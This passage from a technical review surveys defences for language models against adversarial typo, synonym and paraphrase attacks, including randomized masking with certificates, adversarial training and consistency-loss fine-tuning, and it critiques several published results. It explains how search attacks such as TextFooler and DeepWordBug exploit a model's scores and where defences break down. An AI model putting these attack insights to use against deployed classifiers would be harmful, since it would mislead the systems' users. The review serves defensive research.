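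Suppose each copy hides seven of ten words, every copy that shows "dull" votes "negative", and 60% of the rest do too. "Negative" then has 72% of the votes. The looser condition gives 0.72 − 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.504, just enough for a certificate. But if an attacker replaces "dull" with a word that makes every copy showing it vote "positive", "negative" has only 42% of the votes and the answer changes.

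The published figures also seem to be one too high because of a counting error. When 40% of the words are hidden, a changed word remains visible in about 60% of the copies, so neither condition can be met, yet the published figure is one word. The published procedure starts at zero changed words and adds one after each successful check, so it returns one more than the last number it checked. If the researchers ran it as written, the best results should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar process, reports a certificate for one word with only 10% of the words hidden, which is also impossible.

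### Why a vote can look stronger than it is

RanMASK also improved accuracy under actual attacks, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the system combines the copies. It can count one vote per copy, or it can average the scores that the model gives each category. These are accuracies on AG News under DeepWordBug, with the search run against the defended system:

| System | Votes counted | Scores averaged |
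|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.4% | 31.9% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 77.1% | 23.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 51.8% | 39.6% |

Undefended BERT scored 16.6%. If all 100 copies vote for "sports" before and after a change, the score that guides DeepWordBug stays the same, so DeepWordBug can't use it to identify which word to attack. Averaging the copies' scores instead of counting their votes exposes small shifts that the search can use to find vulnerable words.

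A vote therefore protects a system against these particular search programs, but part of that protection would disappear against a program that changed several words at a time. Zeng and colleagues recommend testing defences with averaged scores. Tested that way, RoBERTa with 90% of the words hidden had an accuracy of 42.7% under TextFooler, up from 15.8% without a defence, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.1%. The defence therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about 15% of inputs come from an attacker using TextFooler.

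### Filling the gaps before answering

Most general-purpose language models have had no training on texts full of blanks. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues present SelfDenoise, a method that has the model fill the blanks in each copy before answering it. This combines voting with the self-repair described in the previous section. The researchers tested it on Alpaca, an open model from 2023, and ran the attacks against the defended system.

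| Dataset | Method | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News | None | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News | SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

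Each figure comes from a single run on 200 test items, so one point is two items. The margin of error is about four points either way for accuracies near 90% and seven for those near 60%. SelfDenoise's one-point gain on clean SST-2, its one-point loss on clean AG News and its 1.5-point lead over SAFER under TextBugger are therefore too small to distinguish from chance. Its gains of 12.5 and 11.5 points under DeepWordBug are probably real, though their exact size is uncertain.

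RanMASK and SAFER did worse here than in their own papers partly because both methods normally require training the model on altered copies, which Ji and colleagues did not do with Alpaca. The comparison shows which method works best on a model that nobody can retrain. The attacks were also fairly mild. They could change at most 10% of the words, according to *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same experiment.

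Voting may not have produced the gains. All three methods altered only 5% of the words, or about one word in a twenty-word sentence, so a misspelled word stayed visible in about 95% of the copies and the rest could not outvote them. Alpaca may also have corrected misspellings elsewhere while it rewrote the sentence to fill the blank. In that case, plain self-denoising with one or two calls might have done nearly as well, but the experiment did not include it. Alternatively, votes from the filled-in copies may have agreed more, which would have given the attack less information to work with.

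Certification required hiding far more words. When an attacker could change up to 5% of the words, SelfDenoise's certified accuracy was higher than RanMASK's by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. (These must be relative gains, because accuracies on the 100 test items could only differ by whole percentage points.) But the best results at that level came from hiding 70% of the words on SST-2 and 80% on AG News. When more than 60% are hidden, SelfDenoise deletes the blanks, so Alpaca's guesses at the missing words contributed nothing to these two results. Zhang and colleagues also used RanMASK's counting procedure, so the certified accuracies of both methods may be too high.

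### Certificates for GPT-3.5 and for maths problems

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied the approach to GPT-3.5, which was already an old model by then. Their system has a language model trim the input to its most important words. It makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, keeps the largest group of copies with similar meanings, and takes a vote among those. The table gives the average number of changed words that the certificates cover, from 2,000 items per dataset:

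| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Wang and colleagues also attacked the smaller open model Vicuna-7B. On SST-2, DeepWordBug succeeded on 47.4% of items when the model was defended with RanMASK, 35.7% with SelfDenoise and 31.2% with CluCERT. These results support Ji and colleagues' ranking and come from ten times as many items as theirs, but there is no figure for Vicuna without a defence.

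CluCERT's certificates are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The proof assumes that a copy in which the attacked word is replaced will be the same with or without the attack. That is true when the replacement is a blank, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "dull" to "dark", the copy might contain "dim" instead of "boring". The certificates also cover only changes to the trimmed text, so they don't apply if an attack affects which words survive the trimming. Like RanMASK, CluCERT assumes that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of whether it votes for the winning answer.

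A more basic problem with GSM8K is that a one-word certificate guarantees the same answer whichever word is replaced, even when the replacement should change the answer. If 48 apples become 84, for example, a certified system would still give the old answer, which is now wrong. This kind of guarantee suits news topic classification because one word rarely decides the topic. But almost every number in a maths problem affects the answer, so a valid certificate against any replacement would be a sign that the system was ignoring part of the question.

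### Changes and tasks that the certificates leave out

The mask-based certificates cover a limited number of replaced words, provided the number of words in the text stays the same. They do not cover one of TextBugger's edits, inserting a space into a word, because it turns one word into two and shifts every word after it. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random instead of masking them, which allows certificates that also cover inserted and deleted words.

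Paraphrases are a harder problem because they can change many words at once. A certificate that covers changes to only a few words would not cover rewording "Is this review positive or negative?" as "Does this review express a positive or a negative opinion?" It also would not cover a message from a learner of English who phrases most of a sentence unusually.

Voting also works only when answers can match, as with categories, multiple-choice letters and final numbers. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to ranking search results. If a model wrote 1,000 good letters of complaint, they would probably all be different, so none would have a majority. Masking can also remove essential words from short questions. If a copy of "What is the capital of France?" hides four of the six words, it will usually lack either "capital" or "France", and the remaining words will not show what the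 user wants.

### The number of model calls per answer

RanMASK used 1,000 copies to choose an answer and another 5,000 to certify it, though Zeng and colleagues used 100 when testing attacks. SelfDenoise used 500 copies per certificate. When the model fills in the blanks, each copy takes two calls, so a certificate takes 1,000 calls. Ji and colleagues name running time as the method's limitation. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it looks up synonyms without calling the model, but the model still has to answer the copies.

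These numbers are tolerable for a small classifier that takes a few milliseconds per text. For a chatbot, they would multiply the computation needed for each reply by hundreds or thousands, whereas plain self-denoising adds only one call.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They tune a quick check on a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, it wrongly approves a flipped answer for at most a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%. In an experiment on images, certification took one run of the model instead of 1,950, in addition to 50 runs for the vote, but the share of inputs certified fell from 70% to 56%. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, so the failures could all fall on one kind of text.

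### Small votes with newer models

A vote can use far fewer copies if it doesn't have to provide a certificate. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested votes of two, four or six answers on Claude Haiku 4.5, using 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Voting over paraphrases of the question raised accuracy by 1.8 points over a single call (margin of error ±0.9), and voting over misspelled copies raised it by 1.2 points.

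These gains are on clean questions, where heavy masking usually lowers accuracy. Part of the gain comes from voting itself, since asking the identical question several times also helped. Misspelled copies were not significantly better than identical ones. The baseline was a single call that chose its words with some randomness, which voting helps to cancel out. Misspelled copies produced disagreement on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases, but more of the differing answers were wrong.

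Kozodoi and colleagues did not test questions that already contained errors, so their results don't show that a small vote protects against typos. Paraphrasing may offer little protection because the model writes all the paraphrases in one call. If it misreads "dfull" as "full", every copy will contain the mistake. The extra answers also cost two to six times as much as a single call, and the researchers say a gain of one or two points may not be worth it.

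Voting reinforces a mistake that most of the answers share. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test in which models checked the steps of maths solutions. On altered items, the open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 76.3% with a single answer but 32.0% with a majority vote over repeated answers. Voting alone cannot explain so large a fall. Even if every answer was right on the 32% of items where the majority was right, and half were right on the rest, only 66% of the individual answers would have been right. The individual answers must therefore have been worse than in the single-answer test, perhaps because the sampling settings differed.

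*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random, harmless changes to a prompt shift the model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, so averaging over altered copies would not remove the shift. Subtracting an estimate of it recovered a substantial part of the lost performance without retraining and increased the share of inputs that could receive a certificate. The method is designed for random variation in prompts, and a deliberate attacker's changes may not produce the same shift.

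## Adversarial training against synonym and character attacks

*Adversarial training* changes the model instead of its input. During training, a program searches for the edits that most worsen the current model's performance, and the model then trains on the edited texts. The program repeats this search as the model changes, unlike training on altered copies made in advance. The trained model processes each input in a single call, so almost all the extra computation happens during training.

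Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT or smaller classifiers. Their figures are outdated, but these experiments tested adversarial training more thoroughly than later work on large language models has.

### The objective and one training step

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, θ, to reduce its *loss*, a score that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Let L(f(x; θ), y) be the loss on a text x whose right answer is y, and let S(x) be the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself. Adversarial training looks for

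min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

The attacker finds the most damaging permitted version of each training text (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for the model with the lowest average loss on those versions (the outer minimum).

Suppose the next training text is "The plot was dull", labelled negative, and the attacker may replace "dull" with "boring" or "flat". With made-up probabilities, the model's losses might be:

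| Version | Probability of "negative" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The plot was dull | 95% | 0.05 |
| The plot was boring | 90% | 0.11 |
| The plot was flat | 40% | 0.92 |

The search picks "flat". The training program then calculates how each number in θ affects the loss on that version of the review and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. Afterwards, the model might give "negative" a probability of 55% for the version with "flat". When training returns to this review, the program searches again, because a different word may now raise the loss the most.

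### Why text is harder than images

Adversarial training came from image recognition, where it is easier to search for changes that make a model fail. A picture is a grid of brightness values, and each can change by a tiny amount. A single calculation, the *gradient*, gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise the model's loss fastest. But there is no word a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "boring", so a program has to try real words, and the number of combinations multiplies with each word it can replace.

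In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per IMDB film review. Their genetic attack examined only a tiny fraction of these, altering and combining 60 candidate versions of a review over 40 rounds. This took more than three hours for 1,000 reviews. At that speed, one pass through 20,000 training reviews would take over 60 hours. They judged a search at every training step too slow to try.

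Researchers got around this by searching more efficiently for real substitutions, making small changes to the numbers that represent words, or using a calculation that covers all permitted synonyms at once.

### Searching for real substitutions

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search fast enough to use during training. Their method, A2T, ranks the words in a text by importance with one gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler runs the model once for every word it tries deleting. A2T also uses a smaller model to check that the meaning is unchanged. A2T attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

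The researchers saved more time by searching only before each pass through the data and stopping once they had altered versions of 20% of the training texts. BERT trained for one ordinary pass and three adversarial ones. At the speed above, the searches for 20,000 reviews would still take at least 20 hours on one processor.

On IMDB, A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy from 94.0% to 94.5% and cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 66%. If those success rates are based only on reviews the model classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack rose from about 14% to 32%.

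Yoo and Qi also show that testing a model on saved attacks can overstate its robustness. Their A2T-trained model correctly classified 94% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT. But when they ran TextFooler afresh against the trained model, the attack succeeded on 66% of reviews.

A2T training protected models much less against other synonym attacks than against its own. Across two models and four datasets, it cut the success rate of its own attack by a median of 63%. The success rates of four attacks not used in training, including TextFooler, fell in 30 of 32 comparisons, but by a median of only about 6%. Those four attacks also had looser rules for which replacements count as synonyms, so part of the difference may be because they were stronger.

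### Changing word vectors instead of words

The numbers that represent each token inside a model, called its word vector or embedding, can change by tiny amounts, so the method from image recognition works on them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used it to fine-tune BERT and similar models. One training step goes like this:

1. Add a small random change, δ, to the vectors of the text.
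2. Run the model and calculate how the loss depends on θ and on δ. One backward pass through the model gives both gradients.
3. Save the gradient for θ. Use the one for δ, called g, to move δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest: new δ = δ + α × g ÷ ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it to that length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically for three rounds in all, then update θ once with the average of the saved gradients.

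The gradients for θ are "free" because the search for δ produces them anyway, but three rounds still take roughly three times as much computing as ordinary training.

*FreeLB* mainly aimed to improve clean accuracy, and it raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The researchers measured robustness only to further changes in the vectors, not to altered text. They argued that their attacker was stronger than one limited to text because it could make changes that no real word would produce. That argument holds only if ε is large enough for the attacker to reach the vectors of real synonyms.

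*SMART* (2019) also perturbs word vectors, but it penalises the model whenever a small perturbation changes its output, even if the original output was wrong. A second component limits how much each update can change the model. SMART improved the results of BERT and RoBERTa on several language benchmarks, including GLUE.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested ten existing defences and a new one on BERT, using the same text-altering attacks for each. FreeLB raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 10.3% to 29.4% on IMDB and from 19.1% to 31.6% on AG News, a news topic dataset. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text in both datasets.

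Li and colleagues' version, FreeLB++, removes the limit ε on the perturbation δ and takes more steps, so δ can grow larger. It used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, so training took roughly 30 and 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose to 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB. Clean accuracy was again higher than without a defence, by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB.

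Vector training also helped against misspellings, though it included none. Under TextBugger, which mixes spelling errors with synonyms, accuracy on AG News was 23.5% with no defence, 32.9% with FreeLB and 55.9% with FreeLB++. But FreeLB++'s larger perturbations did not help against every attack. Under BertAttack, accuracy on AG News was 41.8% with FreeLB++ and 43.9% with FreeLB.

### Covering all permitted synonyms at once

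Jia and colleagues avoided the search by calculating a limit on how much damage any combination of synonyms could do. Their method, *interval bound propagation*, starts by putting the vectors of a word and its synonyms in a box. Take made-up vectors of two numbers each:

| Word | First number | Second number | 2 × first − second |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| boring | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
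| tedious | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The first number lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the second between −0.9 and −0.7. If the next layer calculates twice the first number minus the second, the result must lie between 2 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9 and 2 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7. The method calculates such intervals at every layer, up to the final score. If the model would still choose the right answer at the least favourable end of the final interval, no combination of permitted synonyms can change its prediction, and the text counts towards certified accuracy.

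The interval from 0.9 to 1.7 is wider than the real range, 1.0 to 1.5, because the box includes combinations that no word has, such as the first number of "boring" with the second number of "dull". This extra width can accumulate from layer to layer. Training therefore minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the worst-case loss, which makes the intervals much tighter.

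For a small convolutional network on IMDB, this raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 75.0%, and certified accuracy from almost nothing to 74.2%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, so the defence improves overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of inputs come from such an attacker. Each training pass through the data took two to four times as long as usual. After training, checking 1,000 reviews for certificates took five seconds.

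The method did not scale well to deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that it gave no usable certificate for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Misspellings are also difficult to cover because a word has many more possible typos than close synonyms. Jia and colleagues thought interval bounds could handle typos in principle, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the technique to substituted symbols. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier attempt at adversarial training on character edits, which was limited to a fast, approximate search. A slower search still fooled the resulting models.

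Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced the box with a tighter shape, the *convex hull*, which contains only weighted mixtures of the real words' vectors, such as 50% "dull", 30% "boring" and 20% "tedious". Their method, ASCC, uses gradients to find the weights that raise the loss most, then trains the model on that mixture. A penalty pushes the weights towards a single word, so the mixture stays close to something an attacker could type. ASCC works with BERT but gives no certificate.

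These are results from one experiment of each kind, all on IMDB:

| Training method | Model | Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real substitutions (A2T) | BERT | TextFooler | 94.0%, 94.5% | about 14%, about 32% |
| Vector changes (FreeLB) | BERT | TextFooler, at most 10% of words | 92.1%, 93.0% | 10.3%, 29.4% |
| Interval bounds | Convolutional network | Genetic | 89%, 81% | 7.9%, 75.0% |
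| Convex hull (ASCC) | BERT | Genetic | 92.2%, 77.5% | 16.4%, 70.2% |

The last two methods got their much higher scores in tests that favoured them, because the genetic attack could use only synonyms from the list that the defence had trained on. A real attacker would not have this limit. When Li and colleagues gave attacker and defender different lists, ASCC's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was only 19.4%, ten points below FreeLB's. On AG News, where undefended BERT scored 19.1%, ASCC scored 39.0% with the attacker's list and 28.2% without it, so more than half of its improvement depended on knowing the list.

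### Must robustness lower clean accuracy?

In image recognition, researchers widely accept that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on one dataset and 15% on another. With language models, FreeLB and A2T usually raised accuracy on unaltered text by a fraction of a point to a few points, while interval bounds and ASCC lowered it by several points or more.

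One possible explanation is the size of the perturbation set, since a model that must give the same answer over a wider range of inputs has less freedom to fit the clean ones. Li and colleagues varied the limit ε for FreeLB on AG News:

| Limit on the vector change | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
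| 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Raising the limit a hundredfold lowered clean accuracy by half a point and raised accuracy under TextFooler by 15 points. Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy rises with the limit, but their figures for FreeLB fall at the largest setting. When they increased the number of steps instead, FreeLB++ had its highest clean accuracy at five steps and its highest robust accuracy at 30, and both fell beyond that. Size therefore affects accuracy, but within the range people would use, its effect was small compared with the losses from interval bounds.

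The kind of perturbation may matter more than the amount. With ASCC on a convolutional network, the penalty that keeps mixtures close to real words raised clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2% and accuracy under PWWS, another synonym search, from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training on vectors that match no real word had apparently hurt both kinds of accuracy. However, the tighter hull did not always give higher clean accuracy than the box. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the simplest network scored 77.2% with the hull and 79.4% with the box.

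A second explanation is *regularisation*, which means keeping a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Small perturbations have this effect, and it should help most where data is scarce. Consistent with this, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.6% to 88.1% on the small RTE dataset but only from 90.2% to 90.6% on MNLI, a far larger dataset for the same kind of task. The RTE scores varied by one or two points between runs, so that gain is approximate. A2T shows the same pattern, with small gains on its three smaller datasets and small losses on SNLI, which has 550,000 training examples.

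The same restraint can also explain the losses in accuracy. Jia and colleagues' network scored only 86% on its own training reviews, while an ordinarily trained network scored 89% on reviews it had never seen. Their network was underfitting rather than overfitting, and making it larger did not help.

The third explanation is that some supposed synonyms change the right answer. If a program replaces "good" with "bad" but keeps the label "positive", the model is trained on a false example. Yoo and Qi's experiment isolates this best because they trained the same models with two sources of replacements. A2T took words from a table designed to keep opposites apart, and clean accuracy rose in six of eight cases. A variant took words that BERT predicted would fit the gap, which can include opposites because "good" and "bad" fit the same gap in a review equally well. With this variant, clean accuracy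 fell in all eight cases, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

Even a careful synonym table can lead a method to group words with opposite meanings if it chains too many entries together. Jia and colleagues tried grouping each word with its neighbours, those words with their neighbours, and so on. One group ended up with 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including both "excellent" and "terrible".

The choice of settings adds to the disagreement. Dong and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy and accepted whatever clean accuracy resulted. ASCC lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by 14.7 points in their test but by only 4.3 points in Li and colleagues' test, which used a different synonym list.

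Mild perturbations made from real synonyms can improve both clean and robust accuracy, at least on small datasets, so these experiments don't support a fixed trade-off between the two. But the two methods in the IMDB table that reached 70% accuracy under attack each lost eight points or more on clean reviews, even though they had the attacker's synonym list.

### Work on large language models in 2025 and 2026

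Little recent work trains large language models this way to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks. Five searches of the main archive of computer science preprints covered training against typos and synonyms, hidden paraphrases, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, worst-case prompts and perturbed word vectors. The searches did not include news or company websites, so they may have missed unpublished or commercial work.

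The closest match is *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025). Fu and Barez first gave Llama 2 13B 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases, and compared the model's internal activations for each version. The paraphrase that got the worst reply tended to be further from the original than paraphrases usually were from one another. Distance correlated modestly with loss of quality (0.36).

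Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP) adds a perturbation to the model's internal activations to imitate a paraphrase that the model handles badly. An inner loop makes the perturbation as large as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value, on the assumption that a true paraphrase would not change the loss much. An outer loop then trains the model to write the desired reply despite the perturbation. This adds computation to each training step but does not slow the finished model's answers.

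Fu and Barez measured win rates, not accuracy. The win rate is the probability that a judge, GPT-4o-mini, prefers the model's reply to one from GPT-4. The figures compare ordinary fine-tuning with LAP:

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1%, 12.6% | 15.4%, 15.5% | 1.4%, 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9%, 11.1% | 12.6%, 14.1% | 0.0%, 1.6% |
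| Llama 2 13B | 12.5%, 13.3% | 13.2%, 14.1% | 0.0%, 4.0% |

Worst-case win rates improved with LAP but stayed very low, and they were measured on only 100 requests, or 40 for Llama 2. For Llama 3 8B, the rate with LAP was 2.0% in one experiment and 5.0% in another, a difference larger than the improvement from LAP. Training on written paraphrases with a penalty for inconsistent answers reached 3.1% on that model, higher than LAP's 2.0%. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, LAP changed average accuracy by about half a point or less, raising it for Llama 3 and lowering it for Mistral.

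Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested FreeLB on Llama 3 8B to compare it with their own system. They trained about 0.1% of the parameters with LoRA on a single data-centre processor, using three steps per perturbation. They then attacked the model with character edits, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS.

| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, FreeLB | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, FreeLB |
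|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| Combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| Social situations (Social IQA) | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

Compared with no defence, FreeLB cut accuracy under attack by more than half on the common-sense questions but raised it by 43 points on fact checking. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the mismatch between smooth changes to vectors and real edits to text.

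These figures may be unreliable, though. The undefended model did better on attacked HotpotQA questions than on clean ones, which should not happen when an attack alters the same questions to cause errors. The clean gains of 25 and 30 points are also far larger than any that FreeLB gave BERT or RoBERTa. The undefended model may not have had the same fine-tuning on the tasks, in which case much of the apparent benefit came from learning the task.

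Other recent papers provide less direct evidence. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies adversarial training to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested older models such as RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large. Training on attacks made them more robust, especially the larger models, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) continue the work on certified training against synonym attacks.

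*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) presents a training method meant to reduce failures caused by small changes in wording. The method gives extra weight to the parts of a reply that are hardest for the model, and does not search for harmful wordings of the question. Models trained with it scored 4.4 points higher on a set of maths problems and 2.7 points higher on a coding benchmark than models given the same training without the weighting.

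The main practical problem is still whether adversarial training protects against unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that it works against the types of attack used in training. The broadest recent test, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), covered models that rank search results or grade replies. Training on simple edits or on token swaps chosen with gradients made these models more robust to several kinds of swap, without necessarily making them less effective on ordinary input. But the same training did not reliably help when an attacker inserted new text, and training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects.

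## Fine-tuning on misspelled and paraphrased prompts

In *noise augmentation*, developers make altered copies of the training examples and pair each copy with the original's target answer. They make the copies once, before training, without the search for harmful edits that adversarial training involves. For example, a model that trains on "The plot was dull", labelled "negative", also trains on "The plot was dlul" and "The plot was boring" with the same label. The copies make training longer, but the finished model still answers each prompt in a single call.

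Noise augmentation treats the copies as unrelated examples. A *consistency loss* links them by penalising the model when it gives different outputs for two versions of the same input. (Representation alignment, which Agrawal and colleagues tested, applies a similar idea to the numbers inside the model.)

### How the consistency loss works

The usual penalty is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the two versions and M is their average, then

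JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × ln(P ÷ M) over all possible answers. Take made-up probabilities for the film review:

| Version | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| The plot was dull (P) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The plot was dlul (Q) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average (M) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

KL(P, M) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.226

KL(Q, M) = 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) = 0.184

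The divergence is half the sum, 0.205. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they had no answer in common.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. If it gave "negative" a probability of 0.1 for both versions, the divergence would be zero. Training therefore combines the penalty with the ordinary loss on each version:

total loss = λ₁ × loss on clean text + λ₂ × loss on altered text + λ₃ × divergence

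The weights λ set how much each part counts. The ordinary loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability, so with all weights at 1 the example gives 0.105 + 1.204 + 0.205 = 1.514. Most of this is the 1.204 for the wrong answer to the misspelled copy, which plain noise augmentation would also penalise.

### Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning

This three-part loss comes from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024). They developed the method, called PPCL, for voice assistants, which must recognise the intent of a user's request and fill in its slots. In "wake me up at five am this week", the intent is to set an alarm, and the slots are the time ("five am") and the date ("this week").

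They altered such requests by substituting sound-alike words to imitate speech recognition errors ("review aul alarms"), substituting synonyms from a dictionary ("email to novel contact" for "new contact"), or having a language model paraphrase them. They did not test typing errors. These are the losses of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, after ordinary fine-tuning on MASSIVE, a set of requests to Amazon's assistant. The slot score is F1, which counts both missed and wrong labels.

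| Change to the request | Intent accuracy, clean and altered | PDR | Slot score, clean and altered | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes | 89.2%, 74.3% | 0.17 | 79.4, 47.0 | 0.41 |
| Synonyms | 89.2%, 76.8% | 0.14 | 80.8, 72.9 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrases | 87.8%, 80.2% | 0.09 | 81.6, 68.4 | 0.16 |

(The paper prints 82.8% for the clean accuracy in the last row, but only 87.8% fits its own PDR.)

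To find out which part of the loss mattered, the researchers trained the model with and without each part. The next table gives the share of the drop that each version recovered, averaged over the three kinds of change:

| Training | Altered copies | Intent drop recovered | Slot drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty, no answers for the copies | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 15% |
| Noise augmentation | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 49% |
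| Noise augmentation | about 50,000 | 58% | 59% |
| PPCL (both) | 3,000–6,000 | 59% | 69% |

Most of the recovery came from training on the right answers for the altered copies. With the same number of copies, the consistency penalty added 13 points to recovery for intents and 20 for slots. The gains varied widely, with recovery rising from 47% to 85% for slots with synonyms but only from 46% to 47% for intents with sound-alikes. For intents, making ten times as many copies worked about as well as adding the penalty, so the penalty is most useful when good copies are scarce.

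For slots in paraphrased requests, the larger augmentation recovered 74%, compared with 60% for PPCL. This may be because PPCL's penalty compares probabilities averaged over each whole reply. Qiang and colleagues averaged them because a paraphrase can differ in length from the original, so the two outputs don't line up word for word. The average hardly changes if the model swaps two labels, calling the time a date and the date a time, so the penalty would miss that mistake. On SNIPS, another set of requests, paraphrases cut the slot score by 41%, and PPCL recovered only 30% of that loss, one percentage point more than augmentation.

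The paper never gives PPCL's accuracy on clean requests, and the PDRs it reports after training don't show whether training lowered that accuracy. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, the trained model did slightly better on requests with sound-alikes than on clean ones. That could mean the defence worked perfectly or that the clean score had dropped. The test requests also contained the same kinds of change as the training copies.

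### A retest on unseen tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave PPCL a harder test in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 10,240 examples from each of 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Each dataset had several templates, which worded and structured the same request differently but contained no deliberate typos.

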